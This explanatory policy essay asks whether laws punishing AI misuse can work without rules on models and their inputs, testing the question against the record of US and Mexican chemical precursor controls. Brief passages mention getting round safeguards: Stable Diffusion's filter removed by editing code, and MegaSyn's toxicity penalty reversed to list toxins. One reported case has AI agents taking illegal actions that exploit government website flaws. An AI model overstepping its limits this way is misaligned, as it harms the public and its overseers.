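# Can rules against AI misuse work without rules on capabilities and inputs?

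## What misuse-focused AI rules are, and how chemical controls can test them

A misuse rule is a law that punishes a person for using a tool to cause harm. For artificial intelligence (AI), such a law applies to the fraudster who clones a voice or the student who makes a fake nude of a classmate, but puts no duty on the company that built or released the model. Many technology investors and some lawmakers want AI policy to consist mostly of misuse rules. Their opponents want rules that apply earlier, to the models or to what goes into making them. They doubt that the threat of prison is enough when a model can help someone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital network. American legislatures are considering both approaches. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, nearly double the year before; almost 150 passed.

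Governments have faced this choice before with chemicals. They already punished people who made illegal drugs, planted bombs or used poison gas, then added controls on the ingredients. The effects of those controls are evidence of how much punishment can do by itself.

### Misuse rules, capability rules and input rules

A misuse rule punishes people for using a tool to do harm, but doesn't restrict the tool itself. If a man hits his neighbour with a hammer, he goes to prison for assault and the hardware shop goes on selling hammers. A capability rule limits what an AI model may be able to do, or who may have access to a model that can do it. A law requiring geofences on drones would work in a similar way. Many drones already have a geofence, a preset boundary at which the drone warns its pilot and hovers in place, and making geofences compulsory would stop careless and malicious pilots alike.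 An input rule controls what people need in order to make or do something dangerous, such as chemicals, AI chips or computing power. For example, customers in American pharmacies have to show identification to buy cold tablets containing a decongestant that can be used to make methamphetamine. The decongestant is a precursor, a chemical from which someone can make a drug, explosive or chemical weapon.

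Advocates of misuse rules often say they want to "regulate use", which can mean two things. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball distinguished use-level regulation, which sets rules for AI in each setting, such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies, from conduct-level regulation, which covers acts such as fraud whatever technology is used. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical and safety purposes. On the day OpenAI presented GPT-4o, the model guessed a researcher's emotional state through a phone camera, and Ball wondered whether ChatGPT had just become unlawful in European schools. A conduct-level law would not prohibit this, because a person may lawfully infer emotions from someone's face.

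Misuse rules belong to the conduct level, but people on the same side of the debate do not always want the same rules. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argued that the maker of a model can no more rule out harmful use than the maker of a word processor can. He then asked for rules on AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, which would put duties on hospitals and courts even if they had harmed nobody. Ball's position has also changed. In a later proposal for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), he and a co-author argued that a law on frontier AI should regulate large developers as companies.

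### The case for punishing misuse

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is among the most active supporters of misuse rules. It invests in AI startups, and much of its argument concerns the cost of regulation to startups. Writing for the firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argued that the law should treat AI as it treats hammers. Someone who hurts a person with a hammer is held responsible, and lawmakers do not write a separate code on how to make hammers.

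Perault backed the comparison with history. No single law governs how to build a computer. Congress did not regulate the internet's basic protocols, including those beneath websites and email, but courts held people to account for crimes they committed with them. He also argued that rules on development don't achieve their purpose. A compliance regime based on the mathematics inside a model does not change whether a fraudster faces prosecution, and the laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade contain no exception for AI. Such a regime does make it harder for startups to compete, because they lack the dozens of lawyers a large company can assign to the paperwork. Perault would focus on enforcement instead, by giving prosecutors technical training and improving how agencies share information.

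a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* sets out nine pillars for Congress, the first of which is "Punish harmful uses of AI." Congress would state that criminal, civil-rights, consumer-protection and antitrust law apply when the offender used AI. The Justice Department and other agencies would look for gaps, and would get the budget, staff and expertise to bring cases. The roadmap also goes beyond punishment, suggesting that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and the ability to evade human control. It further suggests that developers of the more powerful base models disclose basic facts, such as who built the model, when it came out and what it is for. Neither measure is a capability rule, because neither limits what a model may do. But the disclosure duty falls on developers, and there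 is little point in a federal test of dangerous capabilities unless somebody may act on the result.

There is also a practical argument, made in a February 2026 essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that nobody can contain software. Unlike a drum of chemicals, which has to pass a customs post, a model's weights (the numbers a developer obtains by training it) can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, and anyone with a copy can alter it.

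Some good evidence for this comes from *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), a paper that favours limits on capabilities. It notes that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. It also describes a 2021 experiment with MegaSyn, a program that generates new molecules for drug research and normally penalises those that look toxic. Two researchers who had built MegaSyn reversed that setting, ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and got a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. They had built it from public data and software, so a skilled poisoner could ignore a law against such programs and do the same. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but still think limits are worthwhile, because fewer people could then cause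 the harm.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that a regulator who certifies models by their capabilities would also have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that nobody has invented yet. It recommended continuous safety management, which goes well beyond punishment. The legal economist Steven Shavell made a more general form of the argument two decades earlier, in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). He argued that the less the state knows about the danger of an act, compared with the person who commits it, the later the law should step in. If police cannot tell which gun owners will threaten someone, it may be best to allow people to carry guns and punish those who brandish them. By the same reasoning, a state that cannot tell a security engineer's question about network weaknesses from a hacker's should wait to act until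 somebody breaks into a network.

Misuse-focused rules keep gaining supporters. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, accused policymakers of regulating the wrong thing. In October, Chisholm (2026) stated the whole position in a title, *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. In December, Howell (2026) took a milder position in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, arguing that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of the leading models, and that developers cannot do it alone.

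The hammer comparison works best for harms of a familiar size. An attacker with a hammer injures one person at a time and has to stand within reach of the victim, and the police have a fair chance of finding him. Dynamite is also a tool, but governments control who can own it before anyone misuses it.

### The Misuse Chain and its tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to tell which tools, like dynamite, need restrictions on access and which, like hammers, don't. They define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents, and divide it into stages they call the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the capabilities, meaning an AI model and whatever else the plan needs, and then misuses them. The misuse causes harm, and society responds.

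In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes each victim a personal message that seems to come from a trusted sender. The provider of the AI model can act on the capability by flagging suspicious requests and closing the accounts of people who keep making them. An email company can reduce the harm by filtering the messages before anyone reads them. A prosecutor can respond by charging the sender. Misuse rules apply at this last stage, although the threat of punishment may also deter criminals from starting.

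Some of the steps between AI misuse and harm don't involve AI. Someone with a list of toxins must still make one and spread it to kill anyone. Anderljung and Hazell note that much of the export control around the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, restricts chemicals and their precursors but not information about toxicity. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly argues for looking at the entire chain of risk behind a use, not just the AI system.

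The two camps are closer than they sound. Anderljung and Hazell agree that the police mostly find and punish crimes instead of pre-empting them. They agree too that limits on capabilities are often a blunt tool, because they apply before anyone knows what a user will do. Nearly every limit blocks some good uses along with the bad ones. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and write it as a product:

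Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

Multiplied out, this is the harm that a measure prevents divided by the benefit that it destroys. Above 1, the measure does more good than damage, before anyone counts the cost of running it. (One sentence of the paper has the Targetedness Ratio upside down; the formula is the version that works.)

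Suppose a company runs a chemistry assistant on its own computers. In a year, people use it 100,000 times for legitimate work worth $10 each time, and 100 times for misuses that cause $20,000 of harm each. The Value Ratio is (100 ÷ 100,000) × (20,000 ÷ 10) = 2. The company adds a filter that catches 60% of the misuses and 3% of the legitimate uses. Half of the misusers it stops give up and half find another way, and a blocked chemist loses the full $10. The Targetedness Ratio is (60 ÷ 3) × (0.5 ÷ 1) = 10, and multiplying the two ratios gives a tradeoff of 20. The filter prevents $600,000 of harm and costs chemists $30,000.

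If a free model of the same quality appears elsewhere and 95% of the blocked misusers switch to it, while a cruder filter blocks 40% of legitimate work, the result is 2 × (60 ÷ 40) × (0.05 ÷ 1) = 0.15, and the filter does far more damage than good. Displacement, the shift of a banned activity to another ingredient, method, place or supplier, alone reduces the result tenfold.

A rare catastrophe can dominate this calculation. A 1% chance that one of the hundred misuses causes a $10 billion disaster would raise expected harm by $100 million and the Value Ratio from 2 to 102. Even the crude filter would score about 7.7, provided that it stops a would-be mass killer as often as it stops everyone else. But nobody has measured that 1%, and a determined killer is especially likely to look for another model, so the calculation is more useful for spam than for nerve gas.

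Anderljung and Hazell support limits on capabilities when three conditions are all met. First, measures later in the chain must be too weak. They give the example of nuclear weapons, which states try to keep from spreading because defence is difficult and retaliation risks escalation. Second, the potential harm must be large, either because a tool does more harm than good, as with DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photographs, or because the worst case is terrible in absolute terms, as with new toxins. Third, there must be a way to limit the capability that leaves ordinary users mostly undisturbed, such as a log that lets police trace an output to whoever asked for it. Much of the disagreement with a16z is over the factual question of whether punishment is too weak.

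### What it takes to deter someone

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how punishment works. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from spending his time on something else. Let Y be what the offence brings him, f the punishment in money terms, p the chance of conviction and U the value he puts on an outcome. The expected value of the offence is

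EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this shrinks to Y − pf. Let g be his gain over the best lawful alternative. The threat then deters him when

p × f > g

A fraudster with a cloned voice expects to gain $10,000. He faces a 5% chance of conviction and a sentence he would pay $100,000 to avoid, so the expected punishment is $5,000 and he goes ahead. If the chance of conviction rises to 15%, the expected punishment becomes $15,000 and he stops. Tripling the sentence would have the same effect if he were indifferent to risk. Becker showed that raising the chance of conviction deters risk-takers more than a heavier punishment does, and that the reverse is true of cautious people. He also cited studies of seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Curl and Rozenshtein, drawing on later research, say that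 the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. This is good support for a16z's plan to train and fund prosecutors, which is probably the strongest part of its programme.

The threat of punishment fails to deter when either p or f is close to zero. An attacker who expects to die in the attack does not expect to serve a sentence, so f would be close to zero for him even if conviction were certain. The expected punishment would be too, and any gain would exceed it, including one that exists only in his mind. For an attacker in a country that will not extradite him, or one using a name that nobody can trace, p is close to zero. Suppose it is one in 10,000, and he would pay $10 million to avoid life in prison. The expected punishment is then $1,000. Deterring him from a $10,000 theft would require a sentence he would pay more than $100 million to escape, and no such sentence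 exists.

Laws against attempts and conspiracy can still stop an attacker who expects to die, because they let police arrest him while he is preparing. They can also deter helpers who plan to survive. But an arrest at that stage depends on someone noticing the preparations, and the purchase of a controlled chemical may be one of the few visible signs.

Shavell illustrated the general point with a reservoir. If the police would struggle to catch people who pollute it, the best answer may be a fence. He also showed that punishing an act before it causes harm can deter more people. In his example, a person gains 50 from an act that has a one in ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only when harm occurs, it deters only people with at least 500 to lose, because a tenth of 500 is 50. A fine of 100 that is certain to follow the act itself deters anyone with assets of 50 or more.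 A misuse rule can therefore apply before anyone is harmed, but someone still has to detect the act.

### Six questions

Becker's condition and the Misuse Chain together give four questions to put to any misuse rule.

1. Can the police find and reach the offender? This is Becker's p. Curl and Rozenshtein list the people whom ordinary enforcement tends to miss, among them foreign adversaries and anonymous attackers. With AI, much depends on where the model runs. The provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own computers, can log what users do and cut them off. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, may run on the offender's machine with no one else watching.

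2. Does the threat change behaviour? Even a high chance of arrest achieves nothing with someone who expects to die, or with a teenager who has no idea that the act is a crime.

3. Can society bear the harm that comes before punishment? Imagine 1,000 would-be offenders and a law that deters 99% of them. Ten go ahead. If each commits a $20,000 fraud, the damage is $200,000 and a court can order repayment. If each releases a nerve agent, a 99% success rate is a catastrophe. Curl and Rozenshtein accordingly favour prevention for harms that nobody can reverse or that arrive too fast for a response, while warning that prevention requires prediction and easily sweeps too wide.

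4. Is there an offender at all? Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, reported that some of Anthropic's AI agents had taken illegal actions that exploited flaws in government websites. If no user asked for that, a law against malicious users has nobody to punish, although the law of accidents may still make someone pay. Dhar and Sedoc nonetheless want guardrails on use, in the form of legislation together with monitoring by the companies.

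Input rules can fail as well, and for different reasons, so they need two questions of their own.

5. Is the input hard to replace? If a drug maker can switch to another chemical, or a hacker to another model, the rule mostly burdens lawful buyers. This is the displacement that ruined the filter in the chemistry example.

6. Is the supply concentrated? Regulators can watch a handful of firms, and such firms have reputations to lose. Where it is easy to enter the trade, as Curl and Rozenshtein warn, rules that bind the established firms may only send customers to less scrupulous ones. A stage of supply with few suppliers and few substitutes is a chokepoint, and the makers of advanced AI chips are the usual example.

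### What chemical controls can test

Precursor controls are input rules because they restrict the ingredients of drugs and bombs. They are useful for judging misuse rules because governments introduced them when making the drug or planting the bomb was already a crime, often a very serious one. If a control reduced harm, punishment alone had failed to prevent at least that much of it, but if suppliers then turned to another ingredient or country and the harm returned, the control had failed too.

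A fall in deaths or arrests after a new chemical control proves little without a comparison with what happened elsewhere, because police budgets, prices and the popularity of particular drugs change in the same years as the law. Governments also tend to act when problems are at their worst, and unusually bad years are often followed by better ones whatever the government does.

Chemicals resemble some parts of AI more than others. A precursor is a physical good that is made in a factory and used up. AI chips are also made in factories, but their owners can use them for years. Published weights are closer to a recipe, which anyone can copy and no one uses up. The chemical record is therefore most directly relevant to chips and to the materials an attacker still has to buy after getting advice from a model. It is much less useful for judging whether a government could keep that advice out of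 circulation, because chemical controls mostly did not restrict recipes.

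## Methamphetamine precursor laws in the United States and Mexico

Methamphetamine is a stimulant whose effects resemble those of cocaine but can last up to 12 hours. In 2005, American death records linked it to nearly 1,000 deaths, probably well below the true number, and more than 169,000 people sought treatment for addiction to it or to the related drug amphetamine. Unlike cocaine and heroin, which come from crops, methamphetamine is synthetic, and for many years its makers depended on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in ordinary cold tablets. Making and selling the drug were already crimes when Congress first restricted these chemicals in the late 1980s.

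### What arrests do to drug supply

Nobody has run a clean test of punishment alone. Researchers can only compare more enforcement with less, and their results disagree. Drug prices should rise when police make selling riskier, but of three price studies cited in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), one found no effect, one found that prices fell as enforcement grew, and one found that they rose. One difficulty is that enforcement can respond to prices as well as affect them. If a city hires more drug detectives because cheap heroin has arrived, its figures will look as though the detectives made heroin cheap. The US government nonetheless allocated about $9.8 billion to drug enforcement in 2010, compared with $3.7 billion for treatment and $1.5 billion for prevention.

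A British review, *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy*, is more pessimistic. It finds little evidence either way, and none that arresting dealers or seizing drugs reduces supply for long. Becker's condition for deterrence offers a likely reason. An arrest removes a dealer but leaves his customers, so whoever takes his place gains more from dealing. Prohibition still matters, since heroin would presumably be cheaper if shops could sell it, but once a drug is illegal, extra arrests seem to have little effect.

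The ingredients looked like a better target than dealers, since almost anyone can become a dealer. Making ephedrine or pseudoephedrine takes a large and complex industrial plant, so production is concentrated, as Dobkin and colleagues point out. This gave lawmakers some hope that controlling these chemicals would limit the supply of methamphetamine.

### One loophole after another

The first federal control, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, took effect in 1989. Companies that made or traded bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine had to keep records of their sales, report suspicious deals and give 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. Officials could inspect the records, suspend shipments and disqualify customers. Methamphetamine makers then turned to tablets, which the law did not cover.

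Congress and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) spent the next decade and a half closing gaps of this kind. After the DEA extended record-keeping to ephedrine tablets in April 1994, illegal laboratories soon switched ingredients again, this time to combination ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products. The agency warned the public about the switch in an advisory, *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized*.

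| In force | What the control covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine | Tablets |
| 1994–95 | Tablets with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Tablets that combined ephedrine with another medicine |
| 1996 | Combination tablets with ephedrine | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| 1997 | Pseudoephedrine tablets | Blister packs |
| 2001 | Purchases above 9 grams, down from 24 | Blister packs, still |
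| 2004–06 | Cold tablets in pharmacies, including blister packs | Small purchases by many people, and imports of the finished drug |

Each exemption had a respectable purpose, because people with colds use these products and shops make money from them. But drug makers could also see from each exemption which products to use next.

Some of the laws nevertheless had large effects. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews studies of such controls. After the 1989 act, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by 35% and arrests by 44%. The drug's average purity nationwide fell by about 17 percentage points, though it began to recover after three years. The 1997 rule on pseudoephedrine tablets preceded falls in hospital admissions ranging from 25% in Arizona to 77% in Nevada. The 1996 and 2001 rules had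 no detectable effect. The 1996 rule may have covered products that large producers hardly used, and by 2001 large producers were increasingly in Mexico.

### The shortage of 1995

The sharpest disruption came in mid-1995, when US authorities shut down a source of precursors for illegal laboratories. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) compared prices, purity, hospital records, treatment records and arrests in California before and after the shutdown. They used other drugs as a check, since cocaine and heroin cases should also have fallen if a general change in policing or hospital practice had caused the fall in methamphetamine cases.

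The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, and the share of arrested people who had used the drug fell by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, which does not fit the common belief that methamphetamine causes much of both.

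The price of methamphetamine then returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18. If the 50% fall in admissions faded evenly over those 18 months, the closure prevented as many admissions as California would normally have had in four and a half months. That is a good result for one operation against a supplier, but it did not end the trade.

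Still, the size of the fall is evidence against relying on misuse rules alone, since California was already arresting people for methamphetamine in large numbers in 1994. The closure is probably best seen as enforcement that an input rule made easier. By 1995 chemical companies had to keep records and the DEA had gained more oversight of them, so a company selling far more than its lawful customers needed was easier to spot. A defender of misuse rules could say, with some reason, that the closure was itself a punishment, because the authorities acted against a wrongdoer and did not ban a chemical. But the wrongdoer was a supplier, and a misuse rule in the strict sense puts no duties on suppliers.

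Giommoni and colleagues count the 1995 closure and the Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act, which they date to August 1995, as two separate successful interventions. Their figures for California are almost identical: hospital admissions fell 50% after the closure and 48% after the act, arrests fell 50% and 51%, and treatment admissions fell 35% and 39%. Two groups of researchers probably measured the same shortage and credited it to different causes, since two separate shocks of the same size are unlikely to have hit the same state within months of each other.

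### Cold tablets behind the counter

Small laboratories in the early 2000s got much of their pseudoephedrine from shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of cold tablets containing pseudoephedrine or ephedrine. Shops had to limit how much each customer bought and keep the tablets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most of these states required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act extended similar rules to the whole country during 2006.

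States adopted their laws at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues compared, for each month, states that already had a law with states that did not. They adjusted for permanent differences between states, nationwide changes and each state's own trend. The number of laboratories that police discovered had begun to fall in early 2004, before most of the laws existed. Anyone who simply compared 2004 with 2007 would therefore have attributed the entire decline, of more than half, to the laws.

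By this method's estimate, the laws reduced the number of discovered laboratories by 36%, or about five fewer per state each month from an average of 14. The number fell by 32% for laboratories that could make less than two ounces at a time, 54% for those that could make two to eight ounces, and 22% for the largest, though this last fall may have been due to chance. Weighting laboratories by size gives an estimated loss of about a quarter of production capacity.

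Police do not find every laboratory, so these figures could mislead if the laws changed how hard laboratories were to find. Some police departments did visit people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks, but if those visits made laboratories easier to find, the true fall would be bigger than the recorded one. In the researchers' example, if the number of laboratories halves while the chance of discovering each one rises by a tenth, the recorded fall is 45%.

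This had little measurable effect on the price, purity or use of methamphetamine. The estimated change in price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89 a gram, compared with an average price of $49, and none of the estimates was distinguishable from zero. Purity, if anything, rose slightly. The share of positive drug tests stayed the same among workers and hospital patients, and so did drug arrests. The workplace data end in April 2006, so they are a weak guide to what happened later, but the hospital data run to the end of 2007.

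The laws failed to make methamphetamine scarce, but they reduced the number of laboratories. This is a benefit because laboratories produce toxic waste and can catch fire, often in somebody's home.

### How imports cancelled the price rise

Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, argued that Mexican producers replaced the lost quarter of domestic capacity, which kept the drug from becoming scarcer. Their first piece of evidence is that the laws reduced laboratory seizures most in the middle of the United States. Near the border, imports already dominated the market, so there was less local production to displace. Far from the border, imports cost more to bring in, which probably protected some local producers. The middle of the country had both local production to displace and affordable imports to replace it.

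They then used data on laboratory seizures and prices to build an economic model of the trade and estimate what would have happened if dealers had been unable to switch to Mexican supplies. The precursor laws raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by between 114% and 190%, but the switch to imports cancelled between 62% and 83% of the effect that the laws would otherwise have had on prices.

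If a gram sold for $100 before the laws, and producers would have passed on all of a 114% cost increase without extra imports, its price would have risen by $114. Imports that cancel 62% of that rise reduce it to $43, and imports that cancel 83% reduce it to $19. With a 190% cost increase, the corresponding rises are $72 and $32. The model is therefore consistent with a noticeable price rise, between about 19% and 72%.

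In a later paper, Giommoni and colleagues call the price increases "minimal" in their text, but their table lists rises of 30–35% near the border and 40–55% far from it. The table fits Freylejer and Orr's numbers better than the text does, but it conflicts with Dobkin and colleagues' finding that prices stayed flat. The difference may arise because a comparison between states cannot detect a price rise that spreads to all of them at once, or because the model is wrong about how much of their costs producers passed on. Both studies attribute their results to continued supply of the drug from elsewhere.

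In the model, imports' share of the market also rose, from about 60% to between 75% and 85% near the border, and from about 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest from it. Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market* reports that Mexican methamphetamine was purer and cheaper, that American producers could not compete, and that the DEA recorded only 890 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in the United States in 2019.

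### Mexico's turn

Mexico had been importing more pseudoephedrine than its medicine makers could use. In November 2005 it began to cut imports to what lawful production required. In 2008 it banned pseudoephedrine and ephedrine almost completely. It was the first country in North America to do so, according to Medical Xpress' *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions in Mexico* (2010). The import limits preceded a 12% fall in admissions for methamphetamine treatment in Mexico, and a similar fall in neighbouring Texas, which lasted about a year.

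The largest effect came instead from the Mexican authorities' action in March 2007 against Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a pharmaceutical company they suspected of importing pseudoephedrine illegally. They seized more than $200 million in cash and filed complaints over falsified import permits. Treatment admissions then fell by 56% in Mexico, and voluntary admissions fell by 48% in Texas. The number of Americans who reported in surveys that they had used methamphetamine in the past month fell by 45%. The case also shows how an input rule can help prosecutors, because the authorities could not have filed the complaints over falsified permits if the law had not required permits.

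The ban itself seems to have had less effect than the earlier measures. Treatment admissions in Mexico fell by another 15%, and American figures did not change. By July 2008, the import limits were nearly three years old, the suspect company was out of business, and many producers had already found other ingredients.

Chemists could detect the change of ingredients in drugs that American police seized. Methamphetamine has two mirror-image forms, one more potent than the other. As Mexico tightened its controls, the potent form became less common in seizures and weaker mixtures more common. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni 2024) suggests that weaker drugs may explain why fewer people needed treatment after the 2005 limits, even though surveys found no fall in the number of users.

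Giommoni also found a problem with the dates. The study that reported the biggest fall in the potent form, 62%, dated Mexico's intervention to January 2005, when the country had only decided to tighten its controls. Two other papers by the same researchers date it to November, when the import limits began. January coincides with a sharp turn in the data. Giommoni sees no proof of manipulation, but he questions why the study treated an intention to tighten controls as an intervention.

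The drop in methamphetamine's purity did not last. Midgette and Reuter (2024), in a Brookings Institution paper, describe today's methamphetamine as cheaper and more potent than that of the early 1990s. Wagner (2025), a public health researcher who gave evidence to the US Sentencing Commission, put its purity above 90%, about the same as before the 1995 closure.

### Changing the ingredient

A precursor law usually lists chemicals that companies need a licence or a record to trade. Unlisted chemicals remain legal, so drug makers can avoid the law if they can use one of those instead. Traffickers have bought pre-precursors, chemicals from which they make the controlled precursor themselves. They have also used designer precursors, which chemists create to replace listed ones. Giommoni and colleagues note that designer precursors often have no lawful use. Banning one therefore hardly affects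 ordinary industry, but it also does little good if traffickers have another ready. Chinese controls on fentanyl ingredients have run into the same problem, and rules that define dangerous AI models by a fixed amount of computing power may become less effective in a similar way.

*Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) in 2026, reports that worldwide seizures of methamphetamine tripled between 2014 and 2024, while the quantity of precursors that authorities intercepted fell by 85% and the number of laboratories they dismantled fell by 94%. UNODC attributes these trends to bigger laboratories, moves into countries with weaker controls, and a change in reporting. Some countries no longer count storage and dumping sites as laboratories, which accounts for part of the 94% fall.

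Traffickers have switched back and forth between ingredients. From 2014 to 2021 they relied more and more on alternatives related to a chemical called P-2-P, some of which then came under international control. Since 2022 traffickers in some countries seem to have returned to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two thirds of methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024. So a control that stops mattering in one decade may matter again in the next, and repealing it because traffickers have switched ingredients would make it easier for them to switch back.

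Precursors also differ by region. P-2-P and related chemicals dominate in Mexico and Europe, while ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are more common in East and South-East Asia and in Africa. Producers in Afghanistan have relied heavily on ephedra, which grows there, so import controls can't cut off their supply.

Producers, like their ingredients, can move to other countries. Felbab-Brown (2026), who studies organised crime, told a US Senate drug caucus that over the previous five years Mexican groups had set up methamphetamine laboratories across Europe and in Africa and taught local criminals their methods. Mexico has meanwhile tightened its monitoring of precursors and its controls at ports. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), a study of drug supply chains between China, Mexico and the United States, says that such measures can suppress the flow but that the risk of displacement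 remains high.

### Fourteen successes in 37 attempts

Any single law can look effective or ineffective by chance, so it helps to examine many. In a systematic review, Giommoni and colleagues screened more than 11,000 search results and kept 26 studies with an acceptable design, most of which tracked an outcome over time before and after a control. The studies covered 37 interventions against methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin. The reviewers judged 14 of them effective and 23 ineffective. Users did not seem to switch to other drugs when a control worked.

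Both closures of rogue companies worked, as did five of the ten controls on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 controls on retail sales did. Several of those seven reduced the number of laboratories without any sign that the drug became scarcer. After Mississippi made pseudoephedrine available only on prescription in 2010, for example, laboratory seizures fell by between 50% and 77%, depending on the study, but the price of methamphetamine did not change.

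The review gives three reasons why rules failed. One is that some rules covered chemicals that drug makers were not using. In 2005 the United States restricted mixtures containing acetic anhydride, a chemical used in heroin production, but heroin makers used the pure chemical, which the 1989 act already covered. The heroin market did not change. According to the review, the rule may still have stopped heroin makers from switching to mixtures, but a prevented switch cannot be observed. Another reason is that some rules focused on small producers when large ones supplied most of the drug. American pharmacy limits are the main example.

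The third reason is that traffickers adapt, often by crossing a border. When the Czech Republic restricted sales of cold medicine in 2009, traffickers bought it in neighbouring countries with looser rules. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no fall in arrests or in poisonings that needed hospital treatment after the restriction, but it did find a growing role for organised crime. Czech methamphetamine had come from small home producers, and making the ingredient hard to get locally gave an advantage to groups that could smuggle it. The same thing may have happened in the United States, where the pharmacy limits drove out small laboratories and left the market to Mexican cartels.

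Canada, which introduced three controls between January 2003 and January 2004, had the strangest results. The purity of American methamphetamine rose by about 16 percentage points after the first control and 14 after the second, then fell by 14 after the third. Hospital admissions in Canada rose by about a fifth after each of the last two. Larger and more skilled groups may have replaced small ones, but Giommoni cites research showing that the number of Canadian sellers, importers and exporters was growing at the time. It is hard to see why three similar rules would have such different effects, and he does not explain it.

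The success rate of 14 in 37 does not mean that the next law has a 38% chance of working. The figures for 1995 suggest that two of the 14 successes may be the same event. One team, led by James K. Cunningham, produced 12 of the 26 studies. Twenty of the studies concern the United States, none concerns fentanyl, and the most recent control dates from 2010, before the rise of designer precursors. In seven of the studies, the reviewers saw a high risk that some other event had affected the results.

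### The cocaine result, and why some doubt it

Methamphetamine markets usually recovered within two years. The main exception in the review concerns cocaine. Cocaine producers had long used potassium permanganate, which the 1989 act controlled. Cocaine prices rose by 36%, and the effect lasted a year or two. In the early 2000s, American production and exports of sodium permanganate, a direct substitute, surged. In December 2006 the United States controlled that chemical too, requiring distributors to register with the DEA and keep records of larger transactions. The agency could revoke their licences.

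Cunningham's team found that the price of cocaine in the United States then doubled, its purity fell by 35%, and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. These changes showed little or no reversal, even in data covering up to eight years. Giommoni and colleagues think cocaine is less adaptable than methamphetamine because its producers need coca, which makes it hard for them to move, and have fewer chemicals to choose from. If this is right, the cocaine rule is a model for input controls because it closed off the substitute as well as the original ingredient.

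In a 2015 commentary, which Giommoni discusses, the drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins called the study the most significant drug policy paper of the century, and added that if it wasn't that, it must be wrong. In the title, he asked whether the result was a "miracle from a black box". Researchers could see that the cocaine market shrank after a rule took effect, but nobody had shown what happened in between. Caulkins wanted others to repeat the analysis, test it on data from other countries and look for other kinds of evidence, such as interviews.

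Giommoni adds two objections, the first about timing. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, yet the effects appeared in 2007, almost as soon as the rule came in. Processing happens after the harvest, so the delay from a chemical shortage would be shorter, but even six to twelve months would be a problem for the study. Cunningham's team replied that producers kept no stocks of the chemical. That explains why a shortage would immediately affect laboratories in Colombia, but not why it would immediately affect dealers in New York, who had months' worth of finished cocaine already on its way to them.

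His second objection is that Colombia changed its own policy at the same time. Juan Manuel Santos became defence minister in July 2006 and shifted effort from spraying coca fields to attacking laboratories and shipments. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures rose by 60% and the number of laboratories shut down by 26%. One might expect this shift to cause a sudden drop in American supply in 2007, with or without a rule on permanganate. Midgette and Reuter suggest that cheap methamphetamine may also have contributed to the long decline in American cocaine use by drawing users away. They note that cocaine production in the Andes has grown greatly over the past decade, so a shortage of chemicals can hardly be holding consumption down today.

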